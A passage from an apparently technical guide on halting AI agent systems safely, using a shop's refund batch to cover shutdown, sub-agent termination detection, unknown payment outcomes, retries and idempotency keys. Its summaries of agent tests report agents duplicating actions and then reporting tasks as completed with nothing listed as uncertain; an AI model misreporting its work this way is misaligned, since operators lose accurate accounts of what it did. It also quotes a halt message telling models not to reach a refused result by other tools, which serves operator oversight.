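1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating and starts a grace period, 30 seconds by default.
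2. If the developer has defined a command to run before shutdown, Kubernetes runs it.
3. Kubernetes sends each container a signal that asks its main process to finish.
4. When the grace period ends, Kubernetes kills any process that is still running.

When a refund worker receives the signal, it should stop taking work from the queue, wait for the reply to its current call, and write the outcome to the ledger. If each call has a time limit of 10 seconds, a 30-second grace period is enough. That is too short for the 500-second mailing, so the developer would have to set a longer grace period for that worker or accept an unknown outcome.

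If a separate container in the pod writes the ledger, it might stop before the worker has reported its last refund, because ordinary containers receive the signal in no particular order. The ledger writer should therefore be a sidecar, a type of helper container that Kubernetes stops only after the main containers have ended.

Deleting pods is a poor way to halt an agent. Kubernetes normally replaces a deleted pod to keep the number of pods constant, and the replacement starts taking work from the queue while the old pod is still finishing. Operators therefore have to close the gate before deleting pods.

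A forced deletion is even riskier. Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that its processes have ended, and a new pod with the same name can start before the old processes end. The operator can no longer see the old worker, which may still be sending a refund. Any action that worker was handling therefore belongs in "unknown".

### Telling when the sub-agents have finished

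An agent's sub-agents may still be working after the main agent has stopped. They can't start external actions while the gate is closed, but the operator needs to know that they have finished before shutting the system down or reopening the gate.

Asking each sub-agent whether it is idle is not enough to confirm that draining has finished. Suppose sub-agent A checks orders, and sub-agent B, which writes to customers, is idle. A sends B a message and becomes idle. Both report that they are idle until the message arrives and wakes B.

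Counting messages solves this case. Each sub-agent counts the messages it has sent and received, and the run has finished only if all sub-agents are idle and the total sent equals the total received. Here, A has sent one message and B has received none, so one message must still be on its way.

But the totals can match by accident if the counts come from different moments:

1. The main agent asks A, which is idle and has sent 0 messages and received 0.
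2. B asks A whether a customer returned an order.
3. A wakes up, answers yes, and starts preparing a refund.
4. B receives the answer and finishes its letter.
5. The main agent asks B, which is idle and has sent 1 message and received 1.

The main agent gets totals of 1 sent and 1 received, and both sub-agents were idle when it asked them. It concludes that the run has finished, although sub-agent A is preparing a refund.

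The main agent should therefore ask every sub-agent twice. If all the sub-agents are idle, the totals match, and every individual count is the same in both rounds, the run has finished. In the example, A's counts have changed from 0 and 0 to 1 and 1, so the main agent has to keep waiting. Unchanged counts show that nobody sent or received anything between the two rounds. *A Scalable Algorithm for Decentralized Actor Termination Detection* (2021) likewise states that counts taken at different times are reliable if nobody sends a message in between.

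This assumes that only a message can wake an idle sub-agent. If a timer can wake one too, the system should count the timer as a message sent when it is set and received when it goes off. The system should also count starting a new sub-agent as sending it a message, because otherwise the main agent could overlook a sub-agent that did not exist in the first round.

Agents that form a strict hierarchy can use acknowledgements instead. A sub-agent acknowledges the message that woke it only when it has finished its work and received acknowledgements for every message it sent. *System Description for a Scalable, Fault-Tolerant, Distributed Garbage Collector* uses this method to detect when a search through linked objects has ended. In the example, A would not acknowledge B's question until it had dealt with the refund, so B could not report that it had finished, and the main agent would keep waiting.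 The method needs one acknowledgement per message, which takes very little compute compared with a call to a language model.

Neither method works if a sub-agent crashes, because its counts disappear and it never sends its acknowledgement. The main agent then waits until the drain deadline, and the operator changes any of the crashed sub-agent's ledger entries still marked "sent" to "unknown".

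## Finding out what happened when an outcome is unknown

The drain left two of the shop's 690 sent refunds, numbers 684 and 689 in the batch, with an unknown outcome. The workers sent them at 136.8 and 137.8 seconds, and neither got a reply within the 10-second limit. Somebody at the shop now has to find out whether the two customers got their money.

### Three errors under an unknown outcome

Trofimov and Novikov distinguish what happened from what the sender knows. Software that acts without knowing what happened can wrongly repeat the action, assume that it succeeded, or compensate for it. The table shows each error for one refund.

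| | Repeating | Assuming success | Compensating blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What occurred | The company paid, but its reply got lost | The request got lost, and nobody paid | The request got lost, and nobody paid |
| What the shop observed | A timeout | A timeout | A timeout |
| What the shop did next | Sent the refund again | Recorded the refund as paid | Charged the customer 80 euros to take the refund back |
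| Result | The customer has 160 euros | The customer has nothing, and the books show a payment | The customer has lost 80 euros |

The second row is the same in every column, so no rule based on the timeout alone can pick the right reaction.

Blind compensation, or reversing an action without knowing whether it happened, is an error even when the result is correct. For example, software might charge a customer to reverse a refund whose outcome is unknown. If the refund went through, the charge cancels it, but the software still charged the customer without knowing whether it had paid them anything. A tool can avoid this error by first checking whether the refund occurred and making the charge only if it did.

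Closing the run and doing nothing isn't safe, because a wrong refund may have gone through. Waiting, asking the payment company what happened, and handing the case to a person do no harm in themselves.

In databases, outcomes rarely stay unknown for long, because the machines that share a transaction run a recovery protocol that eventually settles any step in doubt. A payment company runs no such protocol with a shop, so the shop can't find out what happened to a payment unless the company provides a way to check.

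### What counts as evidence

| What the shop has | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A receipt or late reply that confirms the refund | The refund committed |
| A reply that the company has "accepted" the request | The company has the request, but the refund may still fail |
| A refusal that rules the refund out | The refund failed |
| A status query that finds the completed refund | The refund committed |
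| A status query that finds nothing | Nothing yet |
| The original result, returned to a repeat with the same valid key | The refund committed |
| A timeout, a closed connection or a dead worker | Nothing |
| The agent's own report that it finished the task | Nothing |

The shop should search for the refund by idempotency key or order number, because a search by customer and amount might find a different refund of 80 euros. It should also check the record's contents. In one task that Mansoor and colleagues tested, an invoice record could exist while some of its fields were still missing, so a check that the record existed would have passed too early.

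*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authoritative answers to a query, which are correct about the present, from final ones, which will stay correct. A payment company's report that no refund exists can be authoritative but not final if the company is still processing the refund request.

Li proves that repeating a request under the same idempotency key works whether the first attempt got lost, succeeded or is still on its way, provided that the service carries out each key at most once and returns the original result to any repeat. But a repeat pays any refund that never arrived, and the operator may have halted the batch because the refunds are wrong. The shop should repeat a refund only after somebody has decided that the customer ought to get it, and only while the key is still valid.

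Some refunds are safe to repeat without a key. In Li's test environment, the billing service rejects a refund for a charge it has already refunded in full. The shop can't rely on this if the 80 euros are only part of what the customer paid, because a second partial refund would look like a legitimate request.

### Why "not found" is not proof

A query soon after a timeout can miss a refund that has not yet taken effect. If an employee finds no trace of refund 689 at 150 seconds and sends it again, but the original takes effect at 200 seconds, the customer gets two payments.

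Li proves that more checking can't solve this. Suppose a recovery method works without keys, relies only on what it can observe, and always finishes the job within some time *T* if the original request was lost. Now suppose the request wasn't lost but takes effect later than *T*, plus any delay before it shows up in a query. Until *T*, the method's observations are the same as if the request had been lost, so it sends the action again. Then the original takes effect too. A method that waits longer has a larger *T*, but an even later commit causes the same duplication.

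A commit bound breaks the argument by ruling out very late commits. If the shop sent the request at time *s*, the bound is *Δ*, and a completed refund can take up to *λ* to appear in a query, then "not found" proves failure from the time

*s* + *Δ* + *λ*

Suppose the payment company guarantees that a refund takes effect within 15 minutes of sending or not at all, and its query results can lag by a minute. For refund 689, the sum is 137.8 + 900 + 60 = 1,097.8 seconds, or about 16 minutes after the halt.

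The shop should check when the company's 15 minutes start. If they run from acceptance, a request that first waits in an intermediate server can take effect after the summed time has passed. A repeated request also needs its own bound, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because the first request's bound doesn't cover it.

Without a bound, waiting makes a late commit less likely but never rules it out. Li's tests include delays of between 40 seconds and 2 hours, distributed so that a delay of 1 to 2 minutes is as likely as one of 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose that half of the requests that time out with nothing to show have got lost, and the other half will commit after such a delay. If *S* is the share of delays longer than the time waited so far, the chance that a missing refund is still on its way is

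*S* / (*S* + 1)

After 5 minutes, *S* is about 0.61 and the chance is 38%. After an hour, *S* is about 0.13 and the chance is still 12%.

### How well agents handle unknown outcomes

Li built a test environment called LIMBO to measure how often agents repeat an action that has already happened or is about to happen. LIMBO simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injects twelve kinds of fault. It grades each run against a hidden record of every effect. Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs, mostly in a minimal agent program but also in three production ones. The table shows how often agents in the minimal program duplicated an action.

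| Fault | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Action done, then a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action done, then a server error | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, and the action takes effect 90 seconds after sending | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models usually check whether an action happened before repeating it, which works if the action has already taken effect but fails if the request is still pending. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and published it again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after the original request, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra encountered the same fault, asked the simulated on-call operator, and published only once.

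All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the action after such a timeout still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a query with a documented lag, and they waited for that lag to pass, counting from the error. This wait was too short because it allowed for *λ* in the formula above but not for *Δ*.

Giving agents a way to query an action's outcome can even lead to more duplicates. The stronger models duplicated 28% to 31% of the non-repeatable actions they could look up, compared with 13% of the actions they couldn't look up. When they had no query, they asked the operator in 87% of cases, but when they had one, they relied on its answer, which couldn't show requests still in progress.

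Li then added software that made agents wait before checking, and measured how often they completed the task with every action happening exactly once.

| Wait before checking | Exactly once, action 90 seconds late | Exactly once, action 40 seconds to 2 hours late | Mean task time with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the agent | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
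| 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| No set wait, but keys on every action | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

When the delay was short and known, waiting slightly longer than the delay worked better than using idempotency keys. With longer delays, even waiting an hour covered only 82% of cases, and keys did better in a fraction of the time. Across a wider set of faults, offering a key on every action, with no other change, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. When agents repeated a late action under its original key, none of the 432 repeats caused a duplicate.

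A halted shop is in a better position than these agents because it doesn't have to finish the task. An average of 50 minutes is slow for an agent but acceptable for a disputed refund. The duplicates that remained after an hour's wait occurred only because the agent then sent the action again. In the runs with a 90-second delay, agents that never repeated the action produced a duplicate in 1% of 84 cases. The shop can leave refund 689 marked "unknown" overnight if it has to.

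However, it should not let the agent close the case. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. All of these agents had been explicitly told to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% even for faults that a simple check could have resolved. Automatic retries below the model did more damage, cutting exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because the repeat went out before the model received any error.

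The services were simulated, and Li chose the long delays, so the percentages will differ for a real payment company. The proof about late commits doesn't depend on them.

Mansoor and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which is to check before each retry. They gave one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, two tasks at three levels of simulated faults, and ran each combination 25 times with each of two methods, for a total of 300 runs. One method retried without checking. The other retried only if a check showed that the action hadn't happened, and at most once. If the check was inconclusive, it checked again. At the highest fault level, checking cut the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

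The comparison favors the checking method because the prompt for the other method told the agent to retry without checking. A separate test on one task is more useful to a shop that has halted its agents. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and duplicated something in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for agents that checked and then retried. The differences are small, but nothing in the test suggests that the shop would do worse by checking and leaving the retry for later.

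### What tool descriptions leave out

To resolve an unknown outcome, the shop has to know whether the payment tool offers a status query, an idempotency key and a commit bound. The tool's description probably won't include this information. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems.

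Trofimov and Novikov surveyed how servers use these hints. On 27 July 2026 they copied the protocol's official registry and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address to list their tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. About 74% of the tools had at least one hint and 62% had all four. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools, every one with all four hints. Without that publisher, the figures fall to 53% and 30%.

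Many of the hints carry little information. The "destructive" hint was present on 66% of tools, but it is meaningless on a tool that only reads. Only 13% of tools had one that applied, and 3% were marked as able to destroy something.

Even a complete set of hints would not resolve refund 689. The hint about repetition can mark a second call as safe, but it doesn't supply a key. None of the four hints can specify how to look up an earlier call, how late it may take effect, or how to reverse it. Nothing enforces the hints, either. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so some may be safer than their hints suggest, but an agent that reads only the hints can't take advantage of that.

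The shop should therefore get these answers from each provider before an incident and keep them with the tool's settings:

- How can we look up an action by our own reference?
- What is the latest time after sending that it can take effect?
- How long can a completed action take to appear in a query?
- Does the service accept an idempotency key, and for how long?
- What reverses the action, and what does the reversal cost?

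If a provider can't name a latest time, the shop should record that too, because it means that "not found" will never be proof.

### A decision procedure

1. **Query.** Look the action up by its key or order number. If the service shows it as completed, record it as committed. If the service shows a final refusal, record it as failed.
2. **Wait.** If the service finds nothing and has a commit bound, wait until *s* + *Δ* + *λ* and query again. If it still finds nothing, record the action as failed.
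3. **Repeat.** If querying and waiting can't settle the outcome, ask whether the action should happen at all. If it should and the key is still valid, repeat it under the same key once the operator allows it.
4. **Compensate.** If the action should not have happened, reverse it, but only after evidence shows that it committed.
5. **Hand over.** In every other case, give the action to a named person with a deadline.

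Querying and waiting change nothing outside the shop, so the agent can do both during the halt. Repeating an action and compensating for it are external actions, so the gate should refuse them until the operator decides otherwise.

Sometimes, as with many emails, there is no query, bound or key. The person then has to decide whether a duplicate or a missing action would do less harm. Resending "your refund is on its way" is reasonable because a second copy is only a small nuisance. A duplicate order for 500 items of stock would be expensive, so it is better to telephone the supplier.

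A good handover saves the next person from starting again. According to Zhu and colleagues, it should contain the request, its known effects, the possibilities still open, the work still to be done, the next actions allowed and the resources already used. For refund 689, the central part might read: "The request to refund 80 euros was sent at 137.8 seconds and timed out. A query at 150 seconds did not find it. The company could still pay it. Query again after 1,098 seconds and do not resend before then."

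Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a fixed procedure is good enough by comparing five ways of choosing the next step in 37 simulated cases, which included late payments, expired keys and half-finished batches. A safety check blocked any step that could add a duplicate or another violation in any situation the evidence still allowed. Two sets of fixed rules, a method that looked one step ahead and a planner that looked several steps ahead each completed 28 of the 37 cases with proof that the result was safe. Stopping at once completed two. The planner took 9.5 seconds of computing to choose its steps across all the cases, compared with 0.14 seconds for one of the sets of rules.

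Language models did much worse when they had to choose the steps themselves. In a second experiment, two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each worked through 29 cases with and without the planner's advice. They had the same evidence and the same safety check both times. The models safely completed 30 of 58 runs with advice and 9 of 58 without it. The check blocked 123 unsafe proposals with advice and 317 without it.

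The planner had a large advantage over any real shop because it knew every way each simulated service might behave, including the possible commit times. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice from the fixed rules would have helped the models as much. But the rules did as well as the planner when they chose the steps directly, and they are much easier to audit. A shop can reasonably write the procedure as ordinary code that doesn't use the model.

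### The two refunds

At 150 seconds, the employee looks up both refunds by their idempotency keys. The payment company shows refund 684 as completed, so only the reply was lost, and the employee records the refund as committed. The company has no record of refund 689, which stays unknown.

The employee queries refund 689 again at 1,098 seconds, after the commit bound and the query's lag have both passed. The query still finds no trace of it because the request never reached the payment company, so the employee records the refund as failed.

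| Position after both inquiries | Refunds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 688 | €55,040 |
| Failed | 2 | €160 |
| Queued | 310 | €24,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | €80,000 |

The shop now knows how much it has paid out. Handling both timeouts the same way would have been wrong for one of the customers. Resending both refunds without a key would have paid the first customer twice. Assuming both had succeeded would have left the second without a refund, and charging both customers would have taken 80 euros from the second, who had received nothing.

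### What compensation can repair

If some of the 688 refunds turn out to be wrong, the shop may want the money back. A standard software pattern for this is the *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that offsets it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting operations for the completed steps.

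*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to agents. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that can do the job. If neither works, it reverses the logged actions, starting with the latest. It finds the reversing tool in the developer's settings or the tool's description, and otherwise uses a language model to find one.

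Several of RAC's design choices suit a travel booking better than a batch of payments:

- It logs any error as a failure. If it treats a timeout as temporary, it may repeat a refund that went through.
- If it can't find a reversing tool, it assumes that the action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues accept this because treating every such tool as an error would block harmless ones, such as a command that prints text. But it would also overlook an email.
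- It reverses everything. In the refund batch, one refusal from a closed card account could lead it to charge hundreds of customers whose refunds were correct.

Even a well-chosen reversal may not restore the earlier situation. The customer may have spent the refund or may dispute the charge. Other people may also have responded to the original action, as in Trofimov and Novikov's example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the company withdraws it. A reversal also needs its own key, because it can time out and leave the shop with a second unknown outcome.

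It is safer to hold an irreversible action until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) sorts actions into three main classes. It carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails. It delays actions that can safely wait, such as writing a local file, and holds irreversible ones, such as sending an email, until the whole task is ready to commit.

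Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 tasks that failed before completion, so no confirmation email should have gone out. A saga let 400 of the emails through, because an email has no reversing operation. Atomix let none through, and it still sent all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks that succeeded. The result depends on correct labels. When the developers deliberately misclassified the email, 300 of the 500 got out. Atomix also can't release several irreversible actions as a unit. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, it reports a partial result to the operator.

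*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, holding external actions in an outbox until the software has checked the whole task. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an action that has left the outbox unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. If a crash interrupts a task partway through execution, Cordon sends the task to a person for review. Cordon passed all 15 of its recovery trials. It can roll back local files, but Chen and colleagues treat actions that have already left the outbox as cases for audit or compensation.

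The refund agent could work the same way. It would prepare all 1,000 refunds and hold them in the outbox until a person had checked a sample. If they found a fault, the shop could delete the refunds and would have nothing to reverse.

### Should a halted agent be allowed to compensate?

A halted agent should generally not reverse its own earlier actions. Reversals are new external actions, which the halt forbids, and the agent choosing them would be the one under suspicion. For example, an agent that misjudged which customers were owed refunds may also choose the wrong refunds to reverse.

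Automatic reversal can also do far more harm than the original fault. Suppose only 20 of the 680 refunds settled at the halt were wrong. A saga that reversed all 680 would wrongly charge 660 customers a total of 52,800 euros. It might also charge customers whose refunds were still in flight, which is blind compensation.

The best argument against a halt that blocks every reversal is that some reversals can't wait. A hotel may allow free cancellation only until six o'clock, after which the shop or its customer may have to pay a fee. An unreleased card reservation ties up the customer's money.

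For such cases, the operator could approve a short list of exceptions in advance, limited to reversals that only release something, such as a room or a card reservation, and that would become costly or impossible before a person could decide. Each reversal would need evidence that the original action committed. Ordinary code should carry out these reversals through the gate, under a separate run, so that the suspect agent cannot influence what is reversed.

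Charging a customer to recover a refund doesn't belong on that list, because it takes money from the customer and can wait until a person has checked that the refund was wrong.

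## Keeping retries from repeating or reviving stopped actions

While a person decides what to do about a halted refund, other software in the system may already be sending it again. The operator has to know which software does this and how to stop it.

### Which layers retry

Five layers of an agent system can repeat an action without anyone ordering it:

- **The client library**, the code a worker uses to call the payment company. HexDocs' *Error Handling*, the manual for an independently written Stripe library, gives a default of two retries, so three attempts in all.
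- **The agent framework**, which may run a failed tool again. A developer who wraps a framework's call in a general retry policy puts a second retry loop around the framework's own, as *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) points out for calls to models.
- **The workflow engine**, or whatever else restarts crashed work. The search agent in *LongSearchEval* (2026) gives a failed process a second attempt and resumes from a saved checkpoint up to three times.
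- **The queue**, which hands an entry to another worker if the first never confirms it.
- **The model**, which may respond to an error by calling the tool again. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects leave this choice to the model, and argues that the design puts no limit on the number of attempts.

Attempts at different layers multiply. Suppose the library makes up to three attempts per call, the framework runs the tool up to three times, and the queue delivers each entry up to three times. One refund can then go out 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. If the company pays every time and every reply gets lost, the customer receives 2,160 euros instead of 80. If the model proposes the refund again, another 27 attempts can follow.

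Few refunds come near 27 attempts, because the first successful reply ends the retries. Delay is a more common problem. If each attempt times out after 10 seconds, the 27th goes out more than four minutes after the first.

Even one retrying layer can disrupt a drain. The shop could finish its drain at 150 seconds because its workers made only one attempt per refund. With the library defaults above, refund 689 would have timed out at 147.8 seconds and the worker would have sent it again within half a second, about 10 seconds after the halt. The first request never reached the payment company, so this second attempt would have paid the customer. A third attempt, if needed, would have followed at about 159 seconds.

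### How a halt comes to look like a passing fault

Retry software responds according to the kind of error it receives, but several ways of stopping a refund produce the same errors as a brief outage.

| How the operator stops the refund | What the next layer receives | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| The gate answers "service unavailable" | A server error | The library tries again a moment later |
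| The kernel blocks the connection | A connection error | The library tries again a moment later |
| The operator revokes the credential | An "invalid credential" error | A later retry succeeds once somebody installs a new credential |
| The operator kills the worker | No confirmation | The queue gives the refund to another worker |

An idempotency key does not prevent the third case. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, Stripe stores a result under a key only after it starts executing the request. It rejects an invalid credential before that point, so a repeat with the same key and a working credential goes through as a first attempt.

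While the stop holds, such retries are mostly a waste. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, notes that retrying a persistent error uses up budget and time without giving the model any new evidence. The retries become dangerous when the stop ends, because any layer that is still retrying then succeeds at once, although nobody has decided that the refund should go out.

### Making the refusal final

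The gate should therefore return "halted" as a distinct result that no layer treats as a fault. Similarly, Stripe's responses can include a Stripe-Should-Retry header, and a value of "false" means the client should not retry. Stripe's libraries follow this header, and in the library documented on HexDocs, it overrides every other retry rule. If the gate has to use a standard HTTP status code, 403 ("forbidden") is better than 503 ("service unavailable"), which that library retries by default.

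Every intermediate layer has to pass a "halted" response on unchanged. If a framework catches it and reports "tool failed" to the workflow engine, it presents a final refusal as a fault, and the engine may retry the action.

The shop can keep some automatic retries. Li tested a layer that retried only after "service unavailable, try later" or "too many requests". In Li's tests, a service that gave either answer had not executed the request, and the layer left the rate of duplicates unchanged for all four models. The automatic retries that did so much damage in Li's comparison also covered timeouts and other server errors. A correctly written library will keep retrying after "try later", so a halt needs to return a different answer.

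### Sending every attempt through the gate

A gate can stop a retry only if the retry passes through it. If the worker calls the gate once and then calls a library that makes three attempts, the gate checks only the first. The shop should set the library's retry count to zero and write its own retry loop that calls the gate before each attempt.

SoundGate would refuse all of these retries, even without a halt, because it treats a second request with the same run and key as a duplicate. This is safe but also blocks useful retries. A more permissive gate could apply the rule in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), which allows a retry if the first attempt has provably failed for good or if the provider guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no second effect.

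The gate can check the second condition if it stores each action's key, details and time of first attempt. The gate still checks for a halt first, because a key prevents duplicates but does not stop a payment.

### Keeping the halt and the timers under control across a restart

The halt has to be in durable storage, and a restarting worker must read it before doing anything else. Even a stored halt may miss a resumed run, because some systems give resumed runs a new name. If "batch-7" crashes during the halt and resumes as "batch-7-resume-1", a halt on "batch-7" doesn't match the new name. The operator should halt the task, including every run that continues it.

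Retry timers, which are stored instructions such as "try this refund again at 10:05", need separate treatment. If the shop shuts the system down at 10:00 and restarts it at 16:00, every timer due in between is overdue and may fire at once. Suppose the payment company had an outage just before the halt, leaving 100 refunds worth 8,000 euros in total waiting for another attempt. The restart could send out all of that money within seconds.

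When the halt begins, the system should therefore remove pending retries from the scheduler and keep the actions in the ledger, marked "unknown" or "failed". If it only paused the timers, the refunds would still go out without a decision once the timers resumed.

### Why cancelling each attempt is not enough

Operators sometimes cancel attempts one by one but leave the retry rule active. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the effect of this on an overloaded language model. They studied model serving, where a repeated call wastes computing time, rather than external actions, where a repeat can pay a customer twice.

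In one experiment, three open models ran on vLLM, a program that serves models to many clients. The system was overloaded for 107 seconds, and then new calls arrived at 60% of its capacity for 12 minutes. The simulated clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. One call could thus become four, which turned a load of 60% into 240%.

Service recovered every time when clients did not retry. When clients retried without cancelling abandoned attempts, they received no answer to any call made after the overload. Cancelling those attempts raised the share of calls answered to between 12% and 38%, but service still did not recover.

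Traces of one model suggest why. Each retry went to the back of the queue, and the retries that vLLM ran typically started less than half a second before their time limit. Between 79% and 85% of the work on prompts went to attempts that vLLM later cancelled. About a quarter to a half of that work was already on the graphics processor when vLLM cancelled the attempt, so nothing could stop it.

Limiting the retries themselves worked better. A *retry budget*, which refused retries beyond 10% of first attempts, restored service but left many calls from the overload unanswered. *Coalescing*, which attaches a retry to the original call if that call is still running, got every call answered, though some were late. It failed when the system cancelled abandoned calls immediately, because the retry then had nothing to join. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved this.

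The tests used synthetic calls on one version of vLLM and one type of processor, so the percentages will not carry over to other systems. An operator who cancels many agents' model calls at once should still switch off the agents' retries, or the model may stay overloaded for its other users.

### What to tell the model

A retry library can only resend the same refund request, but a model that receives a "refund failed" message may switch to another tool or pass the job to a sub-agent.

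*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents that answers every refused call by instructing the model not to retry the action "through alternative means". The program uses one message for calls that its policy denies and another for calls that a person declines. Sending no reply would often be impossible, because some model interfaces require a result for every tool call.

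Jin and colleagues did not measure how often models follow the instruction. Agentao does not rely on their doing so, because any other tool the model tries must pass the same permission check. The shop needs the same protection, which is another reason to define a halt by its effect.

If the gate refused a refund before any attempt, the message could read: "An operator has halted this run. The refund for order 4711 did not go out. This refusal is final. Do not repeat the request or seek the same result with another tool or a sub-agent. List the unfinished work and end the run." If the refund was already in flight, the second sentence could be false, so the message should instead say that the outcome is unknown and that a person is looking into it.

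A safety layer's messages to the model should not overstate what the software can do. Li tried a safety layer that told models it would check for an earlier effect before any identical retry. When requests took effect late, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model relied on the check, which could not find a request that was still on its way.

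### Making a key that stays the same

If a retry gets past all these safeguards, the idempotency key is the last protection against paying twice. All 27 attempts at a refund together produce at most one payment if they carry the same key and the payment company still has it on record. Several common ways of generating keys remove this protection.

**If an agent uses a new key for each attempt**, the company can't recognise the repeat. In two cases in Li's tests, agents repeated a request that was still on its way and made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The action happened twice in both cases. Adding a key only to the retry is no better. Of 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key, 68% produced a duplicate.

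Stripe's libraries can generate a key and reuse it for their own retries. But when the framework or the queue reruns the worker's code, it makes a new call with a new key. In the three-layer example, the 27 attempts would carry nine different keys, and the customer could receive up to 720 euros. Stripe advises developers whose retries span several calls or restarts to create the key themselves, store it, and supply it every time.

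**A key that depends on the time.** Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent's name, the type of action, its details and a "timestamp bucket", meaning the interval in which the action falls. Their wrapper reuses the key within a single call, so the trouble starts when a restarted worker computes it afresh. If the interval is *b* seconds long and the new attempt comes *d* seconds after the first, the chance of a different key is

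*d* / *b*

as long as *d* is smaller than *b*. With five-minute intervals and a retry after 10 seconds, this is 10/300, or about 3%. After a halt of several hours, the key is certain to differ.

**A retry can repeat an action if its idempotency key depends on the run or on free text.** AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. This key is stable while the workflow runs, but every key changes if the shop continues the batch under a new identifier after a halt. The key also changes if the model writes "arrived damaged" as the reason for a refund the first time and "damaged item" the second.

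For the shop, a good key would be "refund:order-4711:1", made from the order number and a serial number that distinguishes separate refunds for the same order. A random key also works if the shop creates it only once per refund. Either way, the worker should write the key and the complete request into the ledger before the first attempt and resend exactly that request on each retry, because Stripe rejects a reused key if the request details differ. AWS also advises passing the key, or one derived from it, to any sub-agent that takes over part of the work.

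Ordinary code should attach the key, because a model may pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave models a timed-out request, its valid key and the rules for using it. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also showed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials, retried with the invalid one in 11 and left the rest unresolved. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right every time. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, so Luna may do better in normal use, but a key from another request could easily turn up in an agent's logs.

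### How long providers keep keys

Providers don't have to keep idempotency keys forever, and the retention periods they document vary widely. The table draws on Stripe's *Idempotent requests* for version 1 of its API, which covers most of its services, and *API v2 overview* for version 2. The other entries come from the developer pages of Lead Bank, Adyen and Cash App, from TrueLayer's *Add idempotency to your payments requests*, and from Amazon Pay's *Idempotency*.

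| Service | Lifetime of a key | What else to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours | A repeat returns the stored result, even a server error |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours | The key can then serve for a different request |
| Adyen | At least 7 days | No check for repeats sent to another region |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days | A repeat carries out a failed request again |
| TrueLayer | 30 days | The same key with different details gives an error |
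| Cash App | At least 30 days | A repeat sent to another region can pay twice |
| Amazon Pay | Indefinite | Each merchant account has its own keys |

The difference between Stripe's two API versions matters during a halt. Under version 1, repeating a request that ended in a server error returns the same error and pays nobody. Under version 2, the repeat tries to complete the failed request, so a stray retry can issue a refund that the shop thought would not go through.

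If the shop restarts its system in another data centre, a worker there may send its requests to a different region, where the old keys offer no protection.

### A halt that outlasts the key

The payment company completed refund 684, but its reply got lost. Suppose the company keeps keys for 24 hours and nobody has looked up the refund. The 80 euros are part of a larger order, so the key is the company's only reason to reject a second refund.

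1. On Monday at 10:00, the worker sends the refund and the company pays it. The reply gets lost, and the operator halts the batch.
2. On Monday at 15:00, a retry with the same key would only return the original result. The customer would still have 80 euros.
3. On Tuesday at 10:00, the key turns 24 hours old, and the company deletes it.
4. On Tuesday at 16:00, after 30 hours, the operator lifts the halt. A leftover retry goes out with the same key. The company has no record of the key, treats the request as new and pays another 80 euros.

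The code, the key and the request were the same on both days. A test might not reveal the problem, because Stripe promises to keep keys for at least 24 hours but may keep them longer. The Tuesday retry could therefore work in one trial and make a second payment in the next.

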